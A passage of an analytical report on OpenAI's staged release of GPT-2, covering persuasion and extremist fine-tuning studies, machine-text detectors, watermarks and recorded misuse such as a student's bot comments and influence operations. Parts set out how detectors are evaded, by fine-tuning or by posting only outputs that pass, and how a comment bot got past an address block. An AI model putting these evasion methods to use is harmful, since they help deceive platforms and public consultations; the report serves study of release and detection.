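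Miles Brundage, who had signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, co-authored the published study. The journal version discloses that he worked at OpenAI and that the company gave the researchers early access under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds. The results weren't especially flattering to OpenAI, but Brundage helped interpret evidence about a release policy he was partly responsible for.

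The weak effect of GPT-2's articles on policy views does not indicate how persuasive later models can be. Readers in 2019 could not argue with GPT-2, but the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can answer a person's objections one at a time. Studies that measure opinions before and after a conversation with these chatbots have found clear changes.

### Extremist text at Middlebury

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, looked at a different kind of propaganda. They thought extremists might care less about producing convincing fake news than about filling online discussions with comments that pushed their ideology. Such comments could introduce newcomers to a movement or signal to existing members. They would only have to roughly fit the conversation, so GPT-2's factual errors would matter less.

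They collected four sets of texts and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each:

- For white supremacism, they used manifestos by five men who had committed or attempted mass shootings.
- For jihadist Islamism, they used several years of translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State.
- For anarchism, they used 22 issues of a radical magazine and a book.
- For Marxism-Leninism, they used works by Lenin and Mao and texts from Libya and Peru.

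They then generated about fifty passages from each model with the same neutral opening, and several dozen more without one. They had no good way to score ideology directly, so they used two indirect measures. First, they identified the words that were unusually common in each model's output compared with the others. Second, they used a program to sort the passages into four topics by the words they shared.

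The fine-tuned models had picked up the vocabulary of their sources, while the ordinary GPT-2 wrote about a wide range of subjects. The passages fell into fairly clear groups, but the sorting was rough in places. One list of topic words consisted mostly of everyday ones such as "say", "time" and "make", and another contained both "anarchist" and "european". The model fine-tuned on white supremacist texts also produced a passage attacking Christianity, which the researchers traced to a manifesto whose author had set out his opponents' arguments to answer them.

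Both measures count words and ignore their order, so a program that shuffled sentences from a manifesto would also score well. The researchers also read the passages and judged most of them consistent with their sources, but they had not yet asked anyone else to assess them. Their October report listed a closer analysis by linguists and a survey of experts and ordinary readers as future work.

Solaiman and colleagues wrote that Middlebury had confirmed that fine-tuning on narrow material tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. But the study they published did not test human readers, only whether an automatic detector could recognise the text. In its November post, OpenAI also summarised the work as showing that extremist groups can misuse GPT-2. More accurately, three researchers with access to the model had produced passages an extremist might want.

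The study shows that fine-tuning is a real concern, because a short collection of texts was enough to give the model a consistent ideological style. It doesn't show that the passages would recruit anyone, or that extremists lacked material to post. They could already copy or paraphrase the manifestos for free. GPT-2 would help them most when they needed many different comments quickly, such as to get past a filter that removes duplicates, but nobody measured how much labour it would save.

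Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie also did not compare models of different sizes. OpenAI therefore could not tell from their work whether releasing the full model would add to the danger from the 355-million and 774-million-parameter versions, which extremists could already download and fine-tune.

### Probes for bias

The University of Oregon was still developing its bias probes when OpenAI published its November report, so the bias results in the report come from OpenAI's own tests of which associations GPT-2 had learned. Staff collected at least 100 continuations of each prompt and sorted them by hand. GPT-2 usually described a "criminal" as male and connected "God" with Christianity. In the text it generated, female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic violence, and male victims more often suffered shootings and beatings.

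Solaiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two largest models in these respects, except in language. The full model answered a Bangla prompt in Bangla characters more often than the smaller model, although the output was mostly gibberish. Like the Cornell survey, the probes suggested that the last increase in size changed little, but OpenAI described them as preliminary and used only a few prompts.

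### Which findings needed the delay?

Almost all of this research would have been possible after an open release in February. Kreps and McCain needed text from each size of model and people to read it. With the weights, they could have started in the spring, tried more subjects and generated their own stories, and other researchers could have repeated the work without joining a partnership. The Middlebury group could have done the same. Fine-tuning studies didn't need the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues cite a team led by David Adelani that fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to generate fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing.

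While OpenAI withheld the full model, studies of it depended on OpenAI's help. The two million samples OpenAI published could not be used for the Cornell work, which needed the model to continue a chosen news story. OpenAI solved this problem by giving partners the weights, a secure way to generate text, or both. It could have helped many more teams this way, because researchers who want to survey readers need only the text. For the October survey, for example, OpenAI generated the stories itself.

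OpenAI looked for people to study persuasion and extremism, and without its invitation Kreps, McCain and the Middlebury group might have worked on something else. An open release might therefore have led to less organised research, but OpenAI could have released the model to everyone and still invited these researchers and offered them technical help.

The delay gave OpenAI the chance to act on the results before the full model was public. If Kreps and McCain had found in the spring that the full model was far more convincing than the smaller ones, OpenAI could have withheld it, which would have been impossible after a February release. This was the best argument for doing the research first.

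The decisive comparison came too late to be of much use to OpenAI. The survey ran on October 16 and 17, eight weeks after Gokaslan and Cohen had published their copy and less than three weeks before OpenAI released the original. By then, even an alarming result could not have kept a model of that size from the public.

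## Experiments on detecting machine-written text

A website that could automatically recognise GPT-2's output could delete fake reviews and comments, however fluent they were. OpenAI hoped a delay would give researchers time to build detectors. Howard and EFF expected researchers to need the model itself to build them. Several teams, including one at OpenAI, built detectors in 2019 that tested both ideas.

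### Counting words

The simplest detector counts how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs in a text, ignoring grammar and meaning. A weighting called TF-IDF reduces the influence of words that occur in almost every text, such as "the". Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then compares a collection of human texts with a collection of machine-written ones and gives each word or pair a positive or negative weight, depending on which collection it is more typical of. To judge a new text, the detector adds up the weights of the words and pairs in it and converts the total into a probability that a machine wrote it.

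Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI built a detector of this kind to accompany the samples that OpenAI published in May. Humans wrote half the test texts, so guessing would have scored 50%.

| Size of GPT-2 | Accuracy, plain sampling | Accuracy, top-k (*k* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

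The larger models' text was harder to recognise, especially with plain sampling, in which the program draws from the full list of possible words. Top-k sampling, which discards unlikely words, made detection easier at every size. The resulting text contains too few proper names, which are individually rare, and too many pronouns. A spammer who wants readable text will probably use top-k or something like it, so the right-hand column is closer to what would happen in practice.

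Clark and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15% lower on short texts of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph. The fake public comments that worried Zelikman could easily be shorter than that.

### Reading a model's probabilities

Another kind of detector needs no training on examples. It runs the text through a language model and records the probability the model gave each word, based on the words before it. Suppose again that a model gives *dawn* 50% and *noon* 20% after "The ferry left the harbour at". A text that consistently contains likely words such as these, and never an unlikely one, looks machine-made. The detector combines the probabilities for the whole text and compares the result with a threshold.

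It is hard to decide which side of a probability threshold should count as suspicious. Clark and colleagues found that GPT-2's text was less probable than human text under plain sampling but more probable under top-k sampling. Someone who doesn't know which sampling method a spammer used could therefore choose the wrong side.

Using GPT-2 to detect its own text worked less well than counting words, even when the sampling method was known. The full model detected its own top-k output 81.8% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 detected that output just as well, so anyone could have run this test in February 2019 without the withheld weights. The full model was better only at detecting text produced by plain sampling.

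*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) used the same probabilities to help people judge for themselves whether a machine wrote a text. The tool colours each word green if it was among the model's ten most likely choices, yellow if it was in the top hundred, red if it was in the top thousand and purple otherwise. OpenAI's unicorn story came out almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple. A New York Times article and a scientific abstract had much more red and purple.

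They tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. With a 90-second limit, the students judged five texts without the colours, then took a short tutorial and judged five more with the colours. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

The improvement is real but slightly overstates how much the tool helped. Only two of every five texts were written by humans, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The students also always did the coloured round second, after they had practised, and no comparison group did the second round without colours. Nobody had trained the students to spot fakes, but people who take a course on language processing are not typical readers.

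The tool is also evidence that defenders did not need the full model. Its public version used Google's BERT and the smallest GPT-2, both of which anyone could download. Gehrmann and colleagues tested it on samples OpenAI had released from the full model. A simple classifier using the small GPT-2's word rankings scored a synthetic text higher than a human one about 87% of the time, compared with 63% for a classifier that used only word counts.

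Solaiman and colleagues describe a study by Daphne Ippolito and others in which readers had more trouble identifying top-k text as machine-written than text from plain or nucleus sampling, the opposite of what OpenAI found for its detectors. Top-k sampling cuts out unlikely words, which removes absurdities that a reader would notice but leaves a statistical trace that a program can detect. Ippolito's team also found that Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance, but students who had first gone through some examples together did much better.

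### Training a neural network to recognise GPT-2

The most accurate detectors were existing language models given a small final layer that outputs "human" or "machine", then fine-tuned on thousands of labelled texts. These detectors can pick up on patterns running through a whole passage, which word counts miss.

OpenAI built its detector on Facebook's RoBERTa, which, like BERT, is awkward for writing text but well suited to judging finished text. Solaiman and colleagues found that it recognised the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy on passages of 510 tokens. Accuracy passed 90% once passages reached about 70 words. Training on passages of random length considerably improved accuracy on short ones.

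The result depended heavily on which samples the detector had trained on. Solaiman and colleagues trained versions of it on text from each size of GPT-2 and each sampling method, and then tested each version on all the others. These are some of the results on the full model's output:

| Training text | Tested on plain sampling | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, top-k | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
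| 774-million model, nucleus | 93.4% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Full model, nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-k text was almost perfect on other top-k text but no better than chance on plain samples. It had probably learned to associate unlikely words with human writing, so it mistook plain samples, which contain many such words, for human text.

Nucleus sampling made better training material because OpenAI varied the cut-off *p* at random between 0.8 and 1, so a detector could not rely on a single clue. At *p* = 1, nucleus sampling discards nothing and is the same as plain sampling. At 0.8, it discards a fifth of the probability, which makes the text more like top-k output.

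The size of the model that wrote the training text mattered for a similar reason. The small GPT-2 makes crude mistakes, and a detector can score well by learning only those. The full model makes them less often, so a detector trained on its text has to learn subtler signs, which also appear in the smaller models' text. But a detector trained on nucleus text from the smallest GPT-2 scored only about 79% on nucleus text from the full model.

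### What withholding the model did to defenders

These results partly support Howard and EFF. In February, the public could generate text only with the smallest GPT-2, whose output was poor training material for detecting the full model's text. This disadvantage shrank with each release. Training on the 774-million-parameter model's text gave results within about a point of training on the full model's text, whichever sampling method the test used. After that model's release on 20 August, withholding the full model barely hindered the builders of this kind of detector. Before the summer, the disadvantage was partly theoretical because Facebook had not yet released RoBERTa.

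But training a detector required the model's output, not its weights, and the samples from May already included many from the full model. OpenAI also published fake Amazon reviews from a fine-tuned full model, but unfortunately no nucleus samples. Nucleus sampling had appeared in April, and its output was both the hardest to detect and the best for training detectors. Detectors trained only on plain or only on top-k samples scored below 80% accuracy on the full model's nucleus text. Mixing the two would have helped, since Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on several sampling methods performed better on unfamiliar text.

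OpenAI could have filled the gap by running the model for longer and posting another file of its output. That file would have given defenders most of what they needed and been of little use to spammers.

### Is the best generator also the best detector?

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) made the strongest case for releasing the weights themselves. Zellers and colleagues trained detectors on 5,000 articles by their own generator, Grover, and 5,000 real ones, then tested them on 8,000 others. The largest version of Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, while detectors built on BERT and GPT-2 reached around 70%. They concluded that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, and that keeping such models private would leave people with "little recourse".

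They had a good explanation for this. Grover's articles came from nucleus sampling, which picks only from the most likely words, those that together make up a share *p* of the model's probability. Suppose *p* is 0.96 and a human writer picks a word outside that group 4% of the time. The chance that a 100-word human passage contains no such word is 0.96 to the hundredth power, or less than 2%. For a passage of several hundred words, it is practically zero. A detector that can identify exactly which words the generator excluded can therefore spot synthetic text by their absence. A detector built on another model ranks the words differently, so it can't locate the cut-off as precisely.

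About half the gap between 92% and 70% came from using a bigger detector. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the rival detectors had at most 355 million. At that smaller size, Grover scored 79.5% on articles written by the largest Grover, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT. Some of Grover's lead over GPT-2 may also reflect its training on news, although Zellers and colleagues had adapted BERT to news as well.

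OpenAI found the opposite with GPT-2. RoBERTa was consistently better at detecting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of the same size given the same fine-tuning. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text*, a 2022 paper on fake academic writing, also describes results with RoBERTa as contradicting Grover's claim.

*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* reviews RoBERTa studies that used different generators and texts than Zellers and colleagues did, so the studies do not refute what Zellers and colleagues found on their own test.

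One likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of training text. OpenAI could generate as many examples as it liked, whereas Zellers and colleagues assumed that a defender would have few from any particular propagandist. When they allowed only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover and made up the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller Grover, accuracy was around 78%, compared with about 50% without the smaller model's articles. Access to a related generator is most valuable when examples are scarce. This supports releasing some version of a model, but it does not show that defenders need the largest.

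### How to evade a detector

All of these tests assumed that the person generating the text was not trying very hard to hide that a machine wrote it. Fine-tuning is an easy way to hide this, because it changes the vocabulary and style a detector has learned to expect. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and tried their existing detectors on its top-k output. The word counter fell from 92.7% to 70.2%, though about half of that drop came from the reviews being shorter than ordinary web pages. The detector that used GPT-2's probabilities started out weaker but fell less, from 81.8% to 76.2%.

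Middlebury's researchers tried Grover's online detector on text from their fine-tuned extremist models. It labelled only a small share of the passages as machine-written, although it recognised nearly all the human texts. The sample was small, and nobody had trained Grover on such text. Fine-tuned models' output is not always so hard to detect. Solaiman and colleagues report that Grover reached 97% on the fake Amazon reviews that Adelani's team had produced with the smallest GPT-2.

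The Middlebury group saw some value even in a detector that misses nearly all synthetic text, provided that it almost never flags human writing. Suppose it flags 2% of synthetic posts and 0.1% of human ones. An account with 1,000 synthetic posts would collect about 20 flags, while a person who wrote as many would collect about one. A moderator could not rely on any single flag, but could reasonably investigate an account with 20. If the detector also flagged 2% of human posts, the two accounts would look the same. The Middlebury test was too small to show which case is closer to the truth.

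Even more simply, a spammer with a copy of the detector can generate many texts and post only those that pass. If the detector catches 95%, about one in twenty gets through, and generating twenty short comments takes little computation. Because OpenAI published its RoBERTa detector on the same day as the full model, outside researchers had no time to test the detector or build it into a website before the model was public.

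### Why 95% is not enough

The detector's 95% accuracy figure comes from tests in which half the texts were synthetic. On most websites in 2019, the share was far smaller, so a larger proportion of the texts the detector flagged would have been written by people.

If 100 of 10,000 articles are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human-written articles flags 95 of the synthetic ones. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human-written ones, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged articles, or 16%, are synthetic.

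| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

In August, OpenAI wrote that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In the example, a website that deleted everything a 95% accurate detector flagged would remove five human articles for each synthetic one. OpenAI's best detector in November made about fifty times as many mistakes as a 99.9% accurate detector would.

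The target is stricter than necessary in one respect. Missing a fake usually does less harm than accusing an innocent writer, and a website can raise the score at which it flags a text. A detector that caught only half the synthetic articles but wrongly flagged one human article in a thousand would produce 50 correct flags and about 10 false ones, making 83% of its flags correct. OpenAI's headline figure of 95% doesn't show how many fakes its detector would still catch with the threshold set that high.

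A website could also use the detector to choose which articles a moderator should check, reducing the number to read from 10,000 to 590. But the moderator would then have to tell the 95 fakes from the 495 real articles, and readers without help do little better than chance.

OpenAI concluded in November that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and metadata. Metadata is information about a post other than its words, such as how long the author took to type it, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. According to Solaiman and colleagues, large platforms already relied on such signals against human spammers. The signals work just as well against synthetic text, however good the writing gets. Platforms could have improved them with or without the delay, because they did not depend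 on GPT-2.

By the time of the full release, researchers understood detection much better than they had in February, but they had not produced a detector that met OpenAI's own requirement. The delay therefore ended without a working defence in place.

### Detection after GPT-2

Machine-written text soon became harder to detect as models improved. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, the much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2, readers identified synthetic news articles only 52% of the time.

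OpenAI tried again after the chatbot ChatGPT became popular. On 31 January, OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector for text from various companies' models. *AI Correction* (2023), a report on the news site Voicebot, says that the detector recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. In the example above, it would flag 26 synthetic articles and 891 human ones, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

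These figures are not directly comparable with the 95% from 2019. The 2019 detector had to recognise text from one family of models, and OpenAI could generate unlimited samples of it. The later detector had to recognise text from many models and across a much wider range of writing. Websites and teachers have to do the same, so even a perfect GPT-2 detector would have been of little use to them once people had moved on to other models.

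Researchers have since built detectors that make far fewer mistakes, at least on text similar to their training examples. A website using even a very good detector would still have to check its flags. If 1 in 100 texts were synthetic, a detector that caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged only one human text in 200 would be right in about two-thirds of its flags. To show that a detector met OpenAI's stricter target of one mistake in 10,000, its makers would have to test it on tens of thousands of human texts.

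### Watermarks

A developer can also make text easier to recognise while generating it. Researchers at the University of Maryland described one way of doing this in 2023:

1. Before each new word, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red".
2. It slightly raises the probabilities of the green words and then samples as usual.
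3. Anyone with the key can later reconstruct the halves and count the green words.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time, or about 100 times in a 200-word text, and chance will rarely move that total by more than about 15. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, the text will contain about 140 green words. A human text has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching that total by luck, which easily meets OpenAI's requirement from 2019.

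Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts, and when only one wording is correct, the program has little freedom to prefer green words. Rewriting the text with another model can remove them. Google described its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI said that August that it had developed a highly accurate text watermark but was still weighing whether to use it. It worried that people could defeat the watermark by translating or rewording the text, and that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

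The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark synthetic text so that machines can detect it, as far as is technically feasible. The law originally set August 2026 as the starting date. Companies can mark text most easily when people use a model through an API, because the developer's servers choose each word.

People who have a model's weights choose the sampling method and can leave the watermark out. In 2026, anyone can do this with downloadable models far more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI could have watermarked GPT-2's output while it kept the full model on its own servers, but once it released the weights in November 2019, users could have avoided the watermark. Anyone using the Brown copy could have done so from August.

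## Recorded misuse, from 2019 to now

People who downloaded GPT-2 ran it on their own machines, so OpenAI had no record of what they did with it. To find misuse in 2019, its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised hate and disinformation campaigns before, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence.

### OpenAI's search in 2019

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible abusers into three tiers:

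- Amateurs with little skill or money, who act from ideology or curiosity. One example was the Twitter users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages by sending it offensive messages.
- Programmers who can build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling the web with spam.
- States and other well-funded groups with long-term aims, which security experts call advanced persistent threats.

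Amateurs and programmers often swap tools on public forums, so these are a sensible place to look for them. Programmers had already shared software for running GPT-2 as a bot on Reddit and Discord, though OpenAI expected that turning it into a finished tool for abuse would be slow. OpenAI could not observe states through forums and left that monitoring to governments and specialist companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with language models, but did not say which ones or why.

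Solaiman and colleagues found no clearly malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They did find discussion of misuse, which had faded by mid-May, and "a small number of cases of explicit public plans for misuse". OpenAI mentioned only the discussion in its November post, not the plans.

Since the people discussing misuse knew little about machine learning, an easy-to-use program might have helped them more than a larger model. Solaiman and colleagues compared this to the face-swapping app that let anyone make deepfakes, and to LOIC, a program that let unskilled people flood a website with traffic. They expected someone to eventually build a similarly simple service for synthetic text, but could not predict when.

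### A thousand comments about Medicaid

In the last week of October 2019, days before the full release, Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write comments for a federal consultation. Idaho wanted to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the responsible federal agency was collecting comments online. Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) explains that Weiss had learned how much advocacy groups value such comments and realised how easily a bot could flood the website.

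*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss did it. He downloaded 18,896 comments on similar proposals from 17 states and replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's. He then fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using code another programmer published for free. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the best 1,001.

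Weiss's bot submitted the comments from an old laptop between 26 and 30 October, with random pauses between them. After 897 comments, the website stopped accepting connections from his address, so he sent the other 104 through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. By the end, the bot had written 1,001 of the 1,810 comments, or 55%. Weiss had added a short code to each one so that the agency could find it, and he withdrew them all when the consultation closed.

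He also tested whether people could tell the bot's comments from human ones. He recruited 108 readers on Mechanical Turk, who first passed a test on obvious examples. They classified 49.63% of the comments correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing. Some of the bot's comments had flaws, such as one in which a parent complains that a daughter "was laid off from her job one week after her termination".

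Weiss carried out the attack that Zelikman had worried about in February, using the version OpenAI had released on the first day. Almost half the comments he read were usable. Even a perfect model would have saved him only the time he spent reading the rest, or about eleven seconds per usable comment if he spent ten seconds on each one he read. He could have read all 2,082 in under six hours at that speed. The withheld model would have helped little with short comments on a subject that had thousands of earlier examples to copy. It might have helped more on a new subject, where nobody could have fine-tuned the small model so closely.

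Simpler methods had already worked on a far larger scale. Weiss cites an analysis of the 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017, which attributed 96% of them to programs that swapped one phrase for another. Fake comments were already easy to get accepted, even some under the name Elvis Presley. GPT-2's advantage for a fraudster was therefore that it avoided the shared templates that later gave these comments away.

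Weiss was demonstrating a weakness, so his experiment does not count as malicious use. But it shows how little OpenAI knew about how people were using GPT-2. On 5 November, six days after the last comment, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no instances of misuse. A malicious student could have done what Weiss did without the codes and never mentioned it on a forum.

### GPT-2 on Twitter and in web spam

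Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020), in *TweepFake*, collected 12,786 machine-written tweets from 23 accounts that imitated real people. Ten of the accounts used GPT-2 and supplied 3,711 of the tweets, while older and simpler methods produced more than half. The researchers knew of no misuse of such texts. However, they had searched for accounts whose profiles, links or published code mentioned automatic writing. This method is good for finding parodies and hobby projects, but it would miss propagandists because they would not label their accounts this way.

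Paid writing services are better evidence that people used GPT-2 for doubtful purposes. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, bought articles between November 2020 and April 2021 from services whose customers wanted to attract visitors from search engines. Kafkai, which charged $129 for 1,000 articles, said it used OpenAI's models, including GPT-2. ArticleForge, which charged $57 a month for unlimited articles, said it used GPT-2 and two of Google's models. Pu and colleagues could not verify either claim, and neither company seems to have told them which size of GPT-2 it used.

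Filling a website with cheap text to attract visitors resembles the web spam that OpenAI expected from its middle tier, though it is not necessarily fraud. Customers of these services also didn't need the skill or money to prepare a model themselves. If the services' claims were true, they were selling what Solaiman and colleagues had expected, a simple service, about a year after the full release. That would be the closest thing to large-scale spam with GPT-2, though Pu and colleagues bought their articles for research and did not measure what other customers published.

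In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 500 million web pages to look for poor writing. They found a burst of suspicious pages at the start of 2019 and suggested that better text generators might be one reason. The withheld model cannot explain the burst, because almost nobody outside OpenAI could use it then, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 came out only in mid-February.

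The detector also picked up bad writing in general. Two people rated 105 of the pages and tended to find the ones with high detector scores incoherent or badly written. Bahri and colleagues found machine translations, pages stuffed with search terms and sites selling essays to students, none of which required GPT-2. Their study is useful evidence about the quality of the web, but it cannot show how much of it GPT-2 wrote.

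### Scams and propaganda with later models

Cases involving later models are clearer. In autumn 2020, a bot using GPT-3 posted about once a minute on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million users. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), it posed as a person for over a week before the writer Philip Winston became suspicious of how fast it posted and thought its style resembled GPT-3's.

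OpenAI began publishing reports on the abuse of its models in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its June 2025 report of the same title covered comment spam apparently from the Philippines, a probable scam from Cambodia, deceptive job schemes and attempts at covert propaganda with possible links to Russia and Iran.

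OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives more detail about a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages demanding larger and larger payments. The scammers' own records suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

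Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money for scam victims. The group used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and to write in the style of an American attorney. GPT-2 could not have done this work reliably. OpenAI had worried in 2019 about fluent text in bulk, but these criminals wanted a program that could follow instructions, hold a conversation and work in several languages.

The propaganda cases are closer to the original fear. A group linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if they came from different parts of the world. But OpenAI found that synthetic text did not determine how many people a campaign reached. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts were more popular.

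OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, that criticised American data centres, tariffs and technology policy. Neither seems to have attracted much genuine attention. OpenAI put one in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence campaigns by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

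A Russian campaign that OpenAI described in October 2026 did much better. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI gave it the second-highest rating, the first time it had rated any campaign so high. The operators ran a false research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians also posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fake material.

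An Iranian campaign in the same report relied more on synthetic text. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists and to write emails offering the articles to editors. About a dozen real news outlets published or reprinted nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026.

Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which sees only its own users and benefits from looking vigilant. Some of the evidence about impact comes from propagandists who wanted to impress their superiors. CNA notes that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for. There is some outside confirmation, since the FBI warned the public about the false lawyers and a Peruvian news outlet reported on one of the school events. Independent measurement of synthetic text on the web is at an early stage. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated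 by such text, calls itself a "first look".

### How much of February's list came true

OpenAI named four possible misuses when it announced GPT-2. People have since used language models for all four, but the clear cases of malicious use involve much later models.

| Feared in February 2019 | Recorded with GPT-2 | Recorded with later models |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Research demonstrations | Nearly 100 articles by invented journalists, 2025–2026 |
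| Impersonation online | Openly automated accounts that imitated real people, 2020 | False lawyers and a false FBI website, reported 2026 |
| Abusive or faked posts | Weiss's 1,001 comments, which he withdrew, 2019 | Rybar's batches of comments, reported 2026 |
| Spam and phishing | Paid article services that said they used GPT-2, 2020–2021 | Comment spam, reported 2025, and scam messages, reported 2025 and 2026 |

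OpenAI was therefore broadly right about how people would misuse language models, but expected it too soon. The record of GPT-2's misuse could be incomplete, because OpenAI can read requests to ChatGPT and ban accounts, but cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told KJZZ that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught, a risk that a propagandist running GPT-2 on a private computer would not have taken.

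Investigators can easily miss the use of downloaded models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a Chinese campaign against the government's critics that involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned about those models because one person also used ChatGPT to edit progress reports, and it might not have found out otherwise.

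### What silence can prove

OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" fits two opposite accounts of the delay. GPT-2 may have been dangerous, and withholding it prevented harm, or few people may have wanted to misuse it, and the delay was unnecessary. In either case, we would expect little misuse while OpenAI was withholding the model.

The two accounts differ on what should have happened after the full release. If the delay had been holding spammers back, they should have started using GPT-2 once they could get it. This test effectively began on 20 August, when OpenAI released a model whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's. The delay therefore cannot explain the lack of recorded misuse from then until November, although eleven weeks is a short time to build a spam business.

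For short comments, the test began even earlier. Weiss's experiment shows that the smallest model was good enough in February, and OpenAI found nobody using it maliciously that year, so something other than missing weights was probably stopping people. They may have lacked the skill, or found old-fashioned templates sufficient. Threatpost, a computer-security news site, reported in 2021 that anyone could generate millions of poor tweets with GPT-2 for free, but that a believable campaign would also need thousands of Twitter accounts that could get past spam filters.

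The weight a year without recorded misuse deserves as evidence depends on how likely people were to notice misuse. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that GPT-2 was useful to spammers, and an 80% chance that, if it was, somebody would seriously misuse it in the year after release. If it wasn't useful to them, the year would certainly pass without recorded misuse.

| Chance that observers notice serious misuse | Chance of a quiet year if GPT-2 was useful | Chance that GPT-2 was useful, after a quiet year |
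|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | 60% | 38% |
| 10% | 92% | 48% |

A quiet year is strong evidence that spammers had little use for GPT-2 if observers were good at spotting misuse, but it barely changes the starting estimate if they were not. The bottom row is probably closest to the truth for states, which OpenAI could not watch. Observers were more likely to notice a large commercial spam campaign, but they could not rely on detectors to find one. Pu and colleagues tested GLTR, the detector that ranks words by their probability, using the full GPT-2. On a 100-point scale that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, it scored 98.5 on a standard test and 1 on Kafkai's articles.

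There is little sign that the public learned to protect itself during the delay, which could have explained why so little misuse was recorded. In autumn 2019, Weiss's readers could still only guess which text was machine-written, and the Medicaid website lacked a basic test to block automated visitors. OpenAI's own detector did not meet the company's standard for use alone. Misuse that nobody noticed is a more plausible explanation, and a lack of interest in GPT-2 is at least as plausible as that.

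A government agency could have helped settle the question without detecting synthetic text. Starting in early 2019, it could have contacted a random sample each month of people named on public comments and asked whether they had written them. If the share who said no had jumped after the August or November release, that would have been evidence that the delay had held back some misuse, while no change would have suggested that it had not. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 10%, the agency would have needed answers from about 430 people before a release and 430 after it.

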